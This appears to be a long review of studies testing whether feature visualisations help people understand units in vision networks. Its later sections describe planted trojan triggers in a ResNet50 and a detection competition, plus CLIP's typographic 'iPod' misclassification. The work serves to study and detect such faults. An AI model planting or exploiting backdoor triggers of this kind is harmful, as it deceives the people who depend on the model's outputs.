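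People can therefore get information from a picture they do not find clear. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when participants chose the right photograph, and could not explain how the participants had done it. Units that were easy to predict did tend to have pictures with distinct shapes or parts of objects, so clarity and usefulness are probably related, but a picture's clarity is a poor measure of its usefulness.

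The main experiments on prediction recorded intuitiveness, confidence or speed, but not whether participants found the images attractive. Intuitiveness is different from beauty, so these experiments cannot show whether attractive images are more or less informative than plain ones.

### Covering part of a photograph

A participant can choose between a spaniel and a teapot without knowing what in the spaniel activates the unit. Olah and colleagues had claimed that synthetic images show this, because the search adds only what raises the activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore designed a harder test. If people know which part of a photograph causes the activation, they should be able to predict how covering that part will change it.

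Each trial begins with a photograph that strongly activates a unit of GoogLeNet. A program makes two copies and covers part of each with a plain square of 90 × 90 pixels. It places the square where it lowers the activation most in one copy, and where it leaves the activation highest in the other. For a unit that responds to dogs' heads, the square might hide the head in one copy and a patch of lawn in the other. The participant sees nine reference images and chooses the copy that activates the unit more. The instructions avoid technical terms and describe this copy as the image that a machine favours.

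The main experiment divided 250 online participants into five groups of 50, and two of the researchers also did every trial as experts.

| References | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Nine synthetic images | 68 ± 4% |
| Nine natural exemplars, a mixture, or blurred photographs | 66% to 67% |

The mixture consisted of five photographs and four synthetic images. The blurred photographs were sharp only in the area that most affected the unit, as a hint about where to look.

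People shown no references scored above 50%, probably because some answers are easy to guess, since covering the main object usually affects a unit more than covering the background, whatever the unit detects. People shown synthetic images scored eight percentage points higher and made about a fifth fewer errors. Synthetic images did not help significantly more than the other kinds of reference, and the results for experts were similar.

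The experiment gives little support to the claim that synthetic images are better at revealing causes. People learned something about causes from them, but learned about as much from photographs, in which causes and their usual surroundings appear together. Olah and colleagues had suggested that looking at both would help, and many researchers do so in practice, but the mixture did no better than either alone. (It did contain only nine images in total, so participants saw fewer of each kind.)

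*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar experiment with 174 online participants and four conditions, one of them without visualisations. Both the type of visualisation and the network significantly affected how often people were right. This does not show that one way of synthesising images is better than another, because the overall effect of visualisation type could come from the difference between having visualisations and having none.

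Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2023), in *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*, used a matching task to estimate the most people could learn from synthetic images. Participants had to match five sets of natural exemplars with visualisations. The researchers concluded that the visualisations do not explain the units well enough.

### Larger networks and more data

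GoogLeNet is an old and fairly small network. Larger networks might be easier to understand, because they have more units and so need not use one unit for several unrelated things. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this idea on nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Most were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, but two were trained on 400 million captioned images.

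The team tested randomly chosen units with Borowski and colleagues' task, using 84 units per network in the main comparison. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, and about 76,000 of them passed the quality checks. Thirty people judged each unit, far more than in the earlier experiments.

With natural exemplars, people scored around 80% on every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. People scored slightly lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, than on GoogLeNet. Networks that classified photographs more accurately, or made more human-like decisions, were no easier to predict. With synthetic images, the more accurate networks may have been harder to predict.

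Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every network where the team tried both. The team didn't make synthetic images for the vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted method for doing so.

The comparison between networks also depends on how the synthetic images are generated. Researchers had chosen most of the settings by looking at images of GoogLeNet's units. To avoid favouring any network, Zimmermann and colleagues automatically set the number of optimisation steps and the strength of the term that rewards variety, so that the images activated their units to a comparable degree, but they could not revisit every other choice. GoogLeNet's good results with synthetic images may therefore reflect years of adjustment by eye as well as the network itself.

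Training for robustness did make a clear difference: people predicted units from synthetic images substantially better for a robust ResNet50 than for the ordinary version, and significantly better than for all the other networks except GoogLeNet. Images from robust networks are therefore more informative, as well as easier to recognise, which Engstrom and colleagues had already found. Even for the robust ResNet50, though, photographs helped people far more than synthetic images did.

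The scores also fell sharply when the team made the task harder by using photographs from less extreme points in the unit's range of activations, while keeping the references the same. With photographs as references, even a small step away from the extremes led to a large drop, and with synthetic images, accuracy fell close to chance.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder task might be unfair, since reference images from a unit's peak might not help if the unit responded to something else at lower activations. They found that the activations formed a single hump that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. This doesn't fully settle the question, because a smooth distribution can still mix different kinds of content, as in the channel that responded to skiing at its peak and to dog-like animals below it.

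The proofs by Geirhos and colleagues give reason to expect this drop. People who score 80% on the easy task have learned to recognise which images produce a unit's strongest and weakest responses, but they may know little about how it responds to ordinary photographs.

### Answers by elimination

Participants in the forward prediction task may also choose correctly without knowing what the unit detects. They may pick the spaniel only because the teapot resembles the weakly activating references. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what it detects.

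Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. The baseline is therefore above 50% and depends on the network, which makes a score of 80% less impressive than it looks. In the 2023 experiment, people had scored 83% on ResNet50 and 80% on the transformer. Measured from the new baselines, the transformer has the larger gain, about 27 points compared with 23 for ResNet50.

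Elimination may also explain part of the advantage of natural exemplars, because a weakly activating photograph is easier to match with other photographs than with a synthetic image. The second experiment by Borowski and colleagues fits this explanation. Photographs led synthetic images by 8 points when participants saw one strongly activating image, and by 19 points when they saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating images. But the number of images also changed, so the comparison does not isolate elimination. Photographs still did better in the single-image version, where participants had no weakly activating references to use for elimination.

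*Local vs distributed representations* (2024), based on three experiments with 560 participants, identifies another possible problem with the task, which it calls a semantic bias. It could arise if people match images by subject. A participant who pairs a dog with other dogs will often be right even if the unit responds to fur, grass or the outline of an ear.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks that participants cannot solve by ruling out a wrong photograph. In one, participants see an explanation of a unit and click on the part of a new photograph where the unit should respond. In the other, they describe in words what the unit detects and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

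The team applied these tasks to six vision transformers. Two had learned to classify labelled photographs. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) are foundation models, which learn from very large image collections and serve as a starting point for many applications. The study included about 6,000 units, each a direction that a sparse autoencoder had found in a network's final representation. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people.

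A program scores each click against a heat map that estimates how much each part of the photograph contributes to the activation. Let p be the proportion of the heat map with lower values than the clicked spot, and p<sub>μ</sub> the proportion with lower values than the map's average. For a click on a spot above the average, the score is

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p<sub>μ</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>μ</sub>)

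A click where the map has its average value scores 0.5, and a click where it has its highest value scores 1. For example, if 70% of the map lies below the average and the participant clicks on a spot with a higher value than 85% of the map, the score is 0.75. Without this adjustment, units that respond to a small spot would have a different chance level from units that respond to a wide area.

One measure used a language model to score how similar different people's descriptions of the same unit were. The table gives pointing scores as percentages.

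| Network | Pointing | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.43 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B, an older type of network of the same size. This extends the earlier finding that progress in computer vision has not made units easier for people to understand. ImageNet classification accuracy did not significantly predict any of the scores. Pointing scores were higher for networks whose units respond to small, well-defined areas (a rank correlation of 0.91). These correlations are suggestive at best because the study tested only six networks.

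DINOv2 has the highest confidence in the table but the lowest pointing score and agreement. Participants felt they understood its units better than their answers showed. Borowski and colleagues found the reverse, that people predicted well from pictures they did not find intuitive. The DINOv2 result is also direct evidence for Crook's warning that readers may infer too much from images that make sense to them.

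However, the study provides little evidence about feature visualisation on its own, because every explanation combined a synthetic image, made with MACO, with nine natural exemplars and their heat maps. The misplaced confidence in DINOv2 could have come from any of the three.

### Machine judges

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing people on the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet alone would cost about 25,000 dollars. They released the participants' responses as a dataset so that others could develop automatic measures. They also tried two simple measures, how concentrated a unit's response was within an image and how rarely the unit became active, but neither reliably predicted how well people understood the unit.

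Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel later replaced the human participant with a program that measures how similar two images look. According to Colin and colleagues, the program's results correlate with human scores. The results also suggest that networks differ mainly in how many of their units are very hard to predict.

*From Activation to Intervention* uses a general AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, as the participant in a forward prediction task. The task covers 1,000 directions found by sparse autoencoders, and the two photographs in each trial are similar overall but activate the direction very differently. Some explanations include interventions, the method's reconstructions with the direction turned down and up. These are the results for DINOv3 on a collection of bird photographs and on ImageNet:

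| Evidence shown to the model | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Description in words | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| The same, with interventions | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Strongly and weakly activating photographs | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| The same, with interventions | 74.8% | 76.2% |

When the model also saw both kinds of photograph, interventions improved the result in seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset, by at most two points. Adding weakly activating photographs helped more, and references of that kind had also helped in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues. Interventions seem most useful for birds, where photographs of similar species differ in little more than a detail such as the colour of the tail.

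The comparison does not include images synthesised to maximise activation, so it cannot rank them against interventions. It does show that another kind of synthesised image can help a machine judge when added to photographs. The same images may not help people, though, because the model may detect small differences that people miss. *From Activation to Intervention* uses a machine judge partly because many of the directions are hard for humans to describe.

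Natural exemplars also have a weakness, which Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* while automating explanations with AI models that can describe images. In one method, the model described what strongly activating photographs had in common. In the other, called steering, the researchers gave the model a blank white image while artificially turning up one direction inside its vision network, and the model described what it saw.

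For one direction, the photographs led to a description of a bird perched on a branch among blossoms, while steering led to a description of a dense tangle of thin branches with berries. Nguyen and colleagues had used almost the same example, a bird on a branch, to illustrate the ambiguity of photographs. The team comparing the two methods examined 300 directions on which the scores differed most. In one of the two AI models they studied, the method based on photographs with heat maps described 125 background features as animals. When the photographs showed only the areas that activated the direction, the number fell to 19. Steering never made this mistake. The error is probably less common overall, because the 300 directions were unusual cases.

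Steering alone produced worse explanations on most measures. In one test, a diffusion model generated new images from each description, and a program measured how often such an image activated the direction more than a random photograph did. For the AI model Gemma 3, this happened 68% of the time with steering, 79% with photographs and heat maps, and 84% with steering and photographs combined. Steering can apparently correct some errors that photographs cause.

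### Two replies from defenders

Defenders of feature visualisation can object that the forward prediction task favours photographs, because participants use photographs to make predictions about other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people who want to understand a network mostly want to know how it handles natural images. They add that synthetic images were supposed to have an advantage here, since a search that isn't limited to natural images should show more precisely what excites the unit.

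The reply is fair about practical usefulness, but the objection does seem to explain part of the result. In the covering experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, both candidates were copies of the same photograph, so participants could not choose between them by general resemblance to the references. Natural exemplars no longer had an advantage, but synthetic images did not gain a significant one, although they should have if they isolated causes as well as Olah and colleagues had claimed.

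Another objection is that researchers use the images to form hypotheses, which a prediction test does not measure. Borowski and colleagues accept that their task covers only one use of the images. Crook recommends the images for exploration, as do Geirhos and colleagues, and exploration does not require people to predict a unit's response from the image alone. An image could be worth making if it suggested one correct idea that nobody would have had from the photographs. Ferrando and colleagues found background features wrongly described as animals, which shows how photographs can suggest the wrong idea.

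The existing experiments on people leave this possibility open. Most of them used the 2017 method, and studies of newer methods have often measured legibility instead of prediction. For example, participants in the study by Görgün and colleagues rated how well images matched other images rather than predicting how the network would respond. Colin and colleagues collected people's descriptions of units, which are a kind of hypothesis, but everyone who wrote one had seen photographs as well as synthetic images. A better test would show synthetic images to one group and natural exemplars to another, then check each group's descriptions on new photographs chosen to distinguish between the likely causes of a unit's response.

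## What researchers have found with the images

The tests on people did not settle whether a synthesised image can give a researcher a correct idea that photographs would not have given. Defenders of feature visualisation can cite documented cases in which someone noticed something unexpected in an image and turned out to be right. Such a case is stronger evidence for their view if someone checked the idea by other means and if photographs would not have suggested it.

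### Unexpected contents of a category

In 2015 Alexander Mordvintsev and two colleagues at Google synthesised images for the "dumbbell" output of a classifier, and the dumbbells appeared with arms attached. The researchers guessed that the training photographs might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it, but they did not report a count of those photographs. Natural exemplars would probably have shown arms too, but the synthesised images were better evidence that arms affected the network's output, because a search with a weak prior adds only what raises the activation. A direct test would compare the network's "dumbbell" scores for dumbbells on a rack and for arms without dumbbells.

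In *Towards Open Computer Vision Methods*, Offert and Bell (2020) synthesised an image for the "chain link fence" output of InceptionV3, a successor to GoogLeNet, and saw what looked like people confined behind the fence. They then examined the category's 1,300 training photographs and found that between 1% and 5% showed such scenes, depending on what counts as "behind".

This confirms that the scenes exist, but not that they affect the classifier. Offert and Bell conclude that a person behind a fence makes an image more fence-like to the network, but they report no direct test, such as covering the people in those photographs and measuring the change in the fence score. They submitted one of the photographs to Google's reverse image search, which returned the Wikipedia entry on chain-link fencing, although the person was more prominent than the fence. They think Google's algorithm is probably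 connected to ImageNet, but that this cannot be verified. Even if it is connected, the search result is weak evidence about InceptionV3.

The synthesised picture probably made the discovery easier. The chance that nine photographs drawn at random from the category include at least one such scene is 9% if these scenes make up 1% of the category, and 37% if they make up 5%. If people do raise the fence score, the scenes should be more common among the real photographs with the highest fence scores. Counting them there would have tested the conclusion, and might have revealed the scenes without a synthesised picture.

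Offert and Bell also studied a network trained on a small art-historical collection. The image synthesised for portraits emphasised drapery, the folds of the sitters' clothes, rather than faces. They relate this to earlier evidence that networks often rely more on texture than on shape. Natural exemplars would have been ambiguous, because a portrait usually shows a face and clothing together. However, the method may have exaggerated the drapery, because a visualisation tends to fill the frame with repeated parts, which suits folds of cloth better than a face. Covering the face in one copy of a portrait and the clothing in another would show which matters more to the network. Offert and Bell say that heat maps cannot detect features like this one, but that seems too strong, because a heat map that highlighted the clothing in one portrait after another would suggest the same idea.

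### Deserts and dogs' heads

In a picture made for the "sunglass" output, the same two researchers saw sunglasses mixed with parts of bodies and mirrored landscapes, and they mistook the landscapes for deserts. When they checked the training photographs, they found many close-ups of sunglasses that reflected the surroundings or the photographer. The reflections in the picture were therefore real, but they are so common in that category that anyone browsing the photographs would have noticed them.

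Offert and his co-author could correct themselves only because ImageNet's photographs are available. Nobody outside Yahoo can check the scenery in the open_nsfw pictures in the same way.

Synthesising more images helped to correct the first interpretation of unit 143, GoogLeNet's fur detector. Olah and colleagues warn that rewarding variety can add unrelated details, such as eyes, so an eye in one of the varied images is weak evidence about the unit. An image without eyes that still activates the unit is better evidence, because it shows that eyes are not necessary.

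The natural exemplars alone might have been enough, since they included a spoon, which would have made anyone doubt that the unit detected dogs' heads. The varied pictures made it easier to see what the spoon and the dogs had in common.

### Curve detectors

The most thorough investigation is of a family of ten GoogLeNet units that respond to curves. It is part of the Circuits project, which *Zoom In* (2020) introduced to look for meaningful algorithms in the connections between neurons. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) hoped *Curve Detectors* would persuade sceptics that networks contain at least some features that people can name. Curves suited this because they are easy to draw and the units that respond to them are only a few layers from the pixels.

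Each unit's visualisation shows a curve at a particular angle, even when the program rewards variety. Cammarata and colleagues set out four claims to support:

- curves themselves cause the activation, not something that accompanies them;
- each unit responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures;
- the units have no meaningful second function;
- together, the units cover all orientations.

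They relied on synthesised images mainly for the first claim. Because a unit might behave quite differently away from its peak activation, they also studied its response to photographs across its whole range of activations. Most of this work concerned one unit, 3b:379, which is active in 11% of cases across the dataset. The table describes random samples of photographs, with activations measured before the network replaces negative values with zero.

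| Activation of 3b:379 | What the photographs show |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the visualisation |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, for example too flat or at a slightly different angle |
| Near zero | Mostly straight lines or no arc, with some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

Many of the photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so someone who saw only those photographs might have thought it detects clocks. To find out what mattered in each photograph, the team multiplied the activation of every unit in the previous layer by its weight. 3b:379 adds up these products and a constant before the cut-off at zero, so each product is exactly one unit's contribution to the sum. The team then synthesised an image that activated the contributing units, and it showed curves. This is evidence against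 the unit being a clock detector, but it is not an independent check on feature visualisation, because the team used feature visualisation to make the image.

Nick Cammarata also labelled more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing their activations, as curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images or curves at an opposing angle. The four groups separated clearly by activation. Some photographs activated the unit although he had seen no curve in them. The team used further synthesised images to conclude that many of these photographs contained subtle curves he had missed. They may be right, especially as he had begun to see afterimages of curves. However, the blind labels were valuable because they did not depend on synthesised images, and that advantage is lost when such images are used to overrule them.

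Strong activations are rare. The team estimates that most images Cammarata would call curves activate the unit weakly or not at all, though labelling errors may explain part of this. The team therefore also multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs, so that an activation of 500 in one photograph in 1,000 counts as much as an activation of 5 in one photograph in ten. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the weighted total. Cammarata and colleagues think the other 45% consists of labelling errors and noisy images that make the unit misfire. That is possible, but it is a large share to attribute to error.

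The clearest evidence came from drawings. The team drew curves with different angles and radii and recorded how strongly each unit responded. Units responded most strongly to curves with an angle and curvature similar to those in their visualisations, and some of these drawings raised the activation 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and whether the shape was filled in made little difference.

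A straight edge with the right orientation also excites the units slightly, so they might have been responding to any shape with that orientation. To test this, the team drew angles made of two straight lines. A unit responded most when the lines came closest to its preferred curve, and more strongly as the team rounded the corner into an arc. No image prior influenced these drawings, so a prior cannot explain the result.

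The drawings also revealed that barely perceptible changes to a curve could change the activation by several standard deviations, a weakness that the visualisations do not show.

The claim that the units cover all orientations needed some qualification. As the team rotated images, each unit's response rose and fell around its preferred angle, and one unit began to respond as its neighbour stopped. But there were gaps, and units that respond to two orientations only partly filled them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders to GoogLeNet's early layers and found additional curve detectors in the gaps. These detectors were not apparent from single neurons, so even a perfect picture of every neuron would probably not have revealed them.

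Example photographs led researchers to correct their interpretation of unit 4a:406, in the next layer. The unit seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded to curves at two other angles. The photographs showed the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, and Cammarata and colleagues now regard the unit as a detector of tilted circles. They admit that it is a judgement call whether to describe such a unit by a shape or by an object.

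The team say they understood the basics of the curve units at first glance, and months of further work supported that impression. This is a success for the images, although the team had chosen units that were unusually easy to study.

### A circuit built by hand

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) then examined how the network computes curves. A weight between two deep units is hard to interpret without knowing what both units detect. Visualisations can provide provisional labels for the units, such as "line at this angle", that make the weights readable. The researchers used these labels to work out how the network builds curve detectors from edges and lines.

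The researchers tested their account by building a replacement without any training. A small program set the weights of hundreds of artificial units across five layers, following the principles they had inferred. They showed drawn curves to both versions, and the hand-built units responded approximately as the trained ones did across a range of radii and orientations.

This is a demanding test of the labels, because many of them have to be right at once. If the researchers had badly misread the line units, a circuit wired from their labels would probably not have responded to curves in the same way. However, the match concerns only drawn curves, and different weights could produce similar responses. A stricter test would put the hand-built units into GoogLeNet in place of the trained ones and measure how accurately the whole network classifies photographs. Natural exemplars could also have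 provided labels for the early units, but less conveniently, because photographs rarely show a line or an edge on its own.

Members of the same group tested another interpretation by removing a unit that appeared to detect heads and necks facing right. The network then misclassified animals that faced right. If the group had misinterpreted the unit, removing it would probably not have caused such a specific error.

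### Features that people had not thought of

Neuroscientists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals, so researchers could think of them without synthesised images. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a less familiar family of units, which respond where fine detail on one side of an image gives way to coarse, smooth detail on the other. This often happens at the edge of an object photographed against a blurred background. People can easily see the transition but have no everyday word for it. Researchers who saw only natural exemplars might have taken the units for edge or object detectors, because the transition usually coincides with an object's outline.

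The critics are right that legible pictures favour hypotheses about things people can see, but this family suggests that those hypotheses can be new.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), by Goh and colleagues, describes units in CLIP, some of which respond to one subject in several forms. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". The visualisations include lettering as well as faces and objects. This led to the prediction that a label could make CLIP misclassify an object, if a written word excites the same units as the thing it names. The team tested this by attaching a piece of paper reading "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

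The trick works because of the way people use CLIP. *Three times Distill*, a summary in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, quotes the researchers as saying that users can "roll their own classifier" by describing the categories in ordinary language. CLIP then finds the description that best matches the image, and a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on it matches "iPod" well. More carefully worded descriptions reportedly make the error much less common, so the model probably detects the apple as well as the writing.

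The lettering in the synthesised images would have been weak evidence without the apple test. Goh and colleagues used a prior that can steer the search towards chosen content, including text, so some of the lettering may have come from the prior. The apple test used no synthesised images. The natural images that activate these units include pictures of words, so they could have led to the same prediction.

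### Tissue samples

Researchers now also use the images in medicine, where they make more modest claims. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers built on UNI, a vision transformer for microscope images of tissue. One distinguishes nine types of colorectal tissue and another eleven types of cancer.

The team made class visualisations and activation atlases. A class visualisation is an image that maximises the score for one category. An activation atlas starts from the activations that real tissue images produce in a middle layer. The program places similar activations close together on a map, divides the map into a grid, averages the activations in each cell and synthesises an image that reproduces the average.

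Four pathologists independently labelled both scans and synthesised images. The table gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Images | Categories | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | Nine tissue types | 0.75 |
| Class visualisations | Nine tissue types | 0.31 |
| Activation atlas | Nine tissue types | 0.58 |
| Activation atlas | A few broad cancer groups | 0.82 |
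| Activation atlas | Eleven cancer types | 0.11 |

Pathologists fairly consistently recognised the class visualisations for fat, which showed large empty spaces between thin walls, and for lymphocytes, which showed dense clusters of small nuclei. They often confused connective tissue with smooth muscle, which also look alike in real samples. They hardly agreed on the visualisations for the eleven cancer types.

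Gustav and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the difficulty of the categories, because pathologists also agreed less about scans of the cancers. That is probably part of the explanation, but the classifier was 86% accurate on the eleven types, so the scans contain information that distinguishes the types, and the pictures did not convey it well. Some of that information may have little to do with disease. The team did not standardise the colours of the cancer images, so the network could in principle rely on differences in staining between hospitals. Agreement among pathologists would not reveal this, because it measures whether they recognise the same thing in a picture, not whether the network relies on it.

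The study therefore presents the images as exploratory summaries and does not claim to offer causal explanations or mechanistic explanations of individual predictions. It found known tissue features in the images, which is reassuring, but pathologists could have learned the same features from scans. The researchers hope later work will uncover features that pathologists have overlooked.

### Editing the network

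*SALVE*, from December 2025, combines synthesised images with changes to the network. Its main experiments used ResNet-18, a small classifier, adapted to ten ImageNet categories. A sparse autoencoder split the activations near the end of the network into directions. The image synthesised for the direction most closely associated with golf balls began as noise, developed round shapes and ended with the dimpled texture of a golf ball.

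To test what a direction does, the method changes the weights of the final layer. To suppress a direction, it uses the rule

w′<sub>ij</sub> = w<sub>ij</sub> · max(0, 1 − α|c<sub>j</sub>|)

Here w<sub>ij</sub> is the weight from activation j to category i, c<sub>j</sub> measures how much the direction contributes to activation j, and α sets the strength of the edit. With α = 2, a weight whose c<sub>j</sub> is 0.3 falls to 40% of its original value, and one whose c<sub>j</sub> is 0.5 or more becomes zero. Suppressing the main "church" direction reduced the network's accuracy on churches to almost zero and hardly changed its accuracy on the other categories.

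This is strong evidence that the direction matters for recognising churches, but weaker evidence that the pictures show what the direction detects. The method chooses a direction by its average activation on photographs of each category, and the edit does not use the synthesised image, so someone could misread every picture and still make a successful edit. Two other editing methods in the same paper suppressed a category about equally well, and one of them used neither the images nor the sparse autoencoder. A researcher could test the golf ball picture by comparing the direction's activation on dimpled balls and on smooth white ones.

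In the paper's most interesting example, natural photographs were enough to label a feature. The photographs that most activated one direction showed churches and tall, column-shaped petrol pumps, so *SALVE* labels it a "tower" feature. Suppressing it reduced accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly changed it on churches, probably because the network can also recognise churches by other cues, such as stained glass. Suppressing the direction also slightly improved accuracy on chainsaws. This couldn't have been predicted from a picture of a tower, because the effect depends on how the final layer uses the direction.

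### Readings that nobody published

None of these cases shows how often a reading of a picture is correct. Suppose a researcher looks at 200 pictures, forms 40 hypotheses, confirms five and publishes those five. The article would look the same if the researcher had formed only five hypotheses and all had been right. Researchers have little reason to publish a failed reading unless it teaches something, as the sunglasses and the dog fur did. Someone also had to check those readings to discover that they were wrong, because a mistaken reading looks just like a correct one until it is tested.

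Ordinary successes also go unpublished, because an engineer who correctly recognises a stripe detector from its picture is unlikely to write an article about it. The true success rate could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in published cases. Publishing a picture of every unit, as Olah and colleagues did for GoogLeNet, prevents researchers from choosing which pictures to show, but they can still choose which interpretations to report. To estimate the success rate, researchers would have to choose units in advance, write down an interpretation of each picture, test every interpretation and publish all the results. Alternatively, they could plant a known fault in a network and count how many people find it from the pictures.

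## Tests against known answers

People usually can't check their interpretation of a unit's feature visualisation image, because nobody knows beforehand what the unit detects. When researchers do know, they can mark the interpretation right or wrong, however the image looks. They have done this with faults planted in a network, with neurons in living animals and with a computer model of the human brain.

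### Planted faults

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues studied a ResNet50 in which they had planted twelve hidden faults, called trojans, each linking a trigger in the picture to a wrong category. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were styles, such as redrawing the picture with the texture of elephant skin, which made it answer "ice cream". The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which could make it answer "cicada". The patches and styles worked 82% to 100% of the time, and the objects 31% to 43%. The network's accuracy on normal photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

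The team then tested whether people could identify the triggers from synthesised images. For each fault, each method produced 100 images, and the program kept the ten that scored best on the method's own objective, so nobody chose them by eye. Participants saw these ten images and picked the trigger from eight options. A different group of 100 people saw each method's images, and a further 100 saw the images from all nine methods together.

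Four of the nine methods were versions of feature visualisation. They visualised either the output unit for the wrong category or ten inner units that strongly raise that output. They stored the image either as waves, as in the 2017 recipe, or as the output of a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to give smooth shapes. Most of the others synthesised a patch that changes the network's answer when pasted into other photographs. Two of them drew the patch with a generator. A third, SNAFUE, started from such patches and looked for pieces of real photographs that affect the network similarly.

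The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 12.5%.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation, inner units, waves | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, output unit, waves | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| TABOR (patch with a penalty on its size) | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Feature visualisation, inner units, small network | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
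| Adversarial patch (pixels changed directly) | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Feature visualisation, output unit, small network | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Patches from a retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| Patches from a generator with altered activations | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

People did no better than guessing with the wave-based images, even though these come from the most widely used recipe. That recipe was developed on GoogLeNet, however, and often works badly on newer networks. When a small network stored the image instead, the score for the same output unit was 37%, and the score for the smiley emoji rose from 12% to 97%. The network being tested and its fault were the same in both cases, so whether people could find the fault depended on how the program stored the image.

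That is hard to reconcile with the claim that an image becomes less faithful as it becomes more legible. Here a different constraint made the picture more informative about something the network does. However, the test favours legible pictures, because Casper and colleagues chose triggers that the general public would easily recognise. A generator that has learned to draw objects has an advantage when the trigger is an object such as a sandwich. If the trigger had been an invisible pattern of the kind Ilyas and colleagues studied, the same generator might not have shown it.

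A legible picture can also lead people to the wrong answer. Of the 100 people who saw patches from the generator with altered activations, 98 identified the fork. Only one person in 100 identified it from the patches of the retrained generator, a closely related method, when about 12 would have done so by guessing. Those patches must have made another option look more likely. People who saw all nine sets of images scored 8% on the styles, which is also below chance. Every group in the experiment saw images, so part of the shortfall could come from options that people avoid anyway.

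Pictures of inner units helped less than pictures of the output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through many units at once, and that pictures of single units also show features unrelated to the fault. Looking at a few units may therefore not be enough to understand a network's behaviour.

They argue that synthesis has an advantage over methods that depend on a dataset, because a dataset can't reveal a trigger it doesn't contain. They also tried 16 methods that highlight the important parts of a given image. Even with the patch in the image, most barely did better than an edge detector. The argument for synthesis is strong for patches and styles but weaker for forks, which do occur in photographs. The comparison did not include plain natural exemplars, and someone who looked through the photographs that the network wrongly calls cicadas might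 well notice the forks.

Casper and colleagues list further limits. The test used only twelve faults, and its multiple-choice questions included the right answer among the options. Planted faults also tend to be unusually strong associations, so real faults are probably harder to find.

### Four secret triggers

A later competition removed the list of options for part of the test. The network had four more faults, triggered by ordinary objects, which the organisers kept secret. Entrants could use any method to find them. Casper, Yun and colleagues published the guesses in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024). The table's column headings give each trigger and the wrong category it leads to.

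| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| TextCAVs | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Prototype Generation | Right | Right | Right | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Right | Basket | Right | Right |
| SNAFUE | Right | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Fifteen of the twenty guesses were right, which is impressive without a list of answers to choose from. In some of the wrong guesses, the entrant may have correctly identified something that raises the category's score but missed the planted fault, since a barrel looks like a drum and boxing gloves go with a punching bag. An output unit responds to many things, and a picture of its strongest response may not include the one an investigator is looking for.

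Prototype Generation, the entry closest to ordinary feature visualisation, had this problem. It changes pixels directly and uses only weak priors, because its developers, Tagade and Rumbelow, wanted to avoid details that look sensible but do not come from the network. They found that maximising the output tended to obscure the planted trigger with the category's normal features, so they replaced the objective with one based on similarity.

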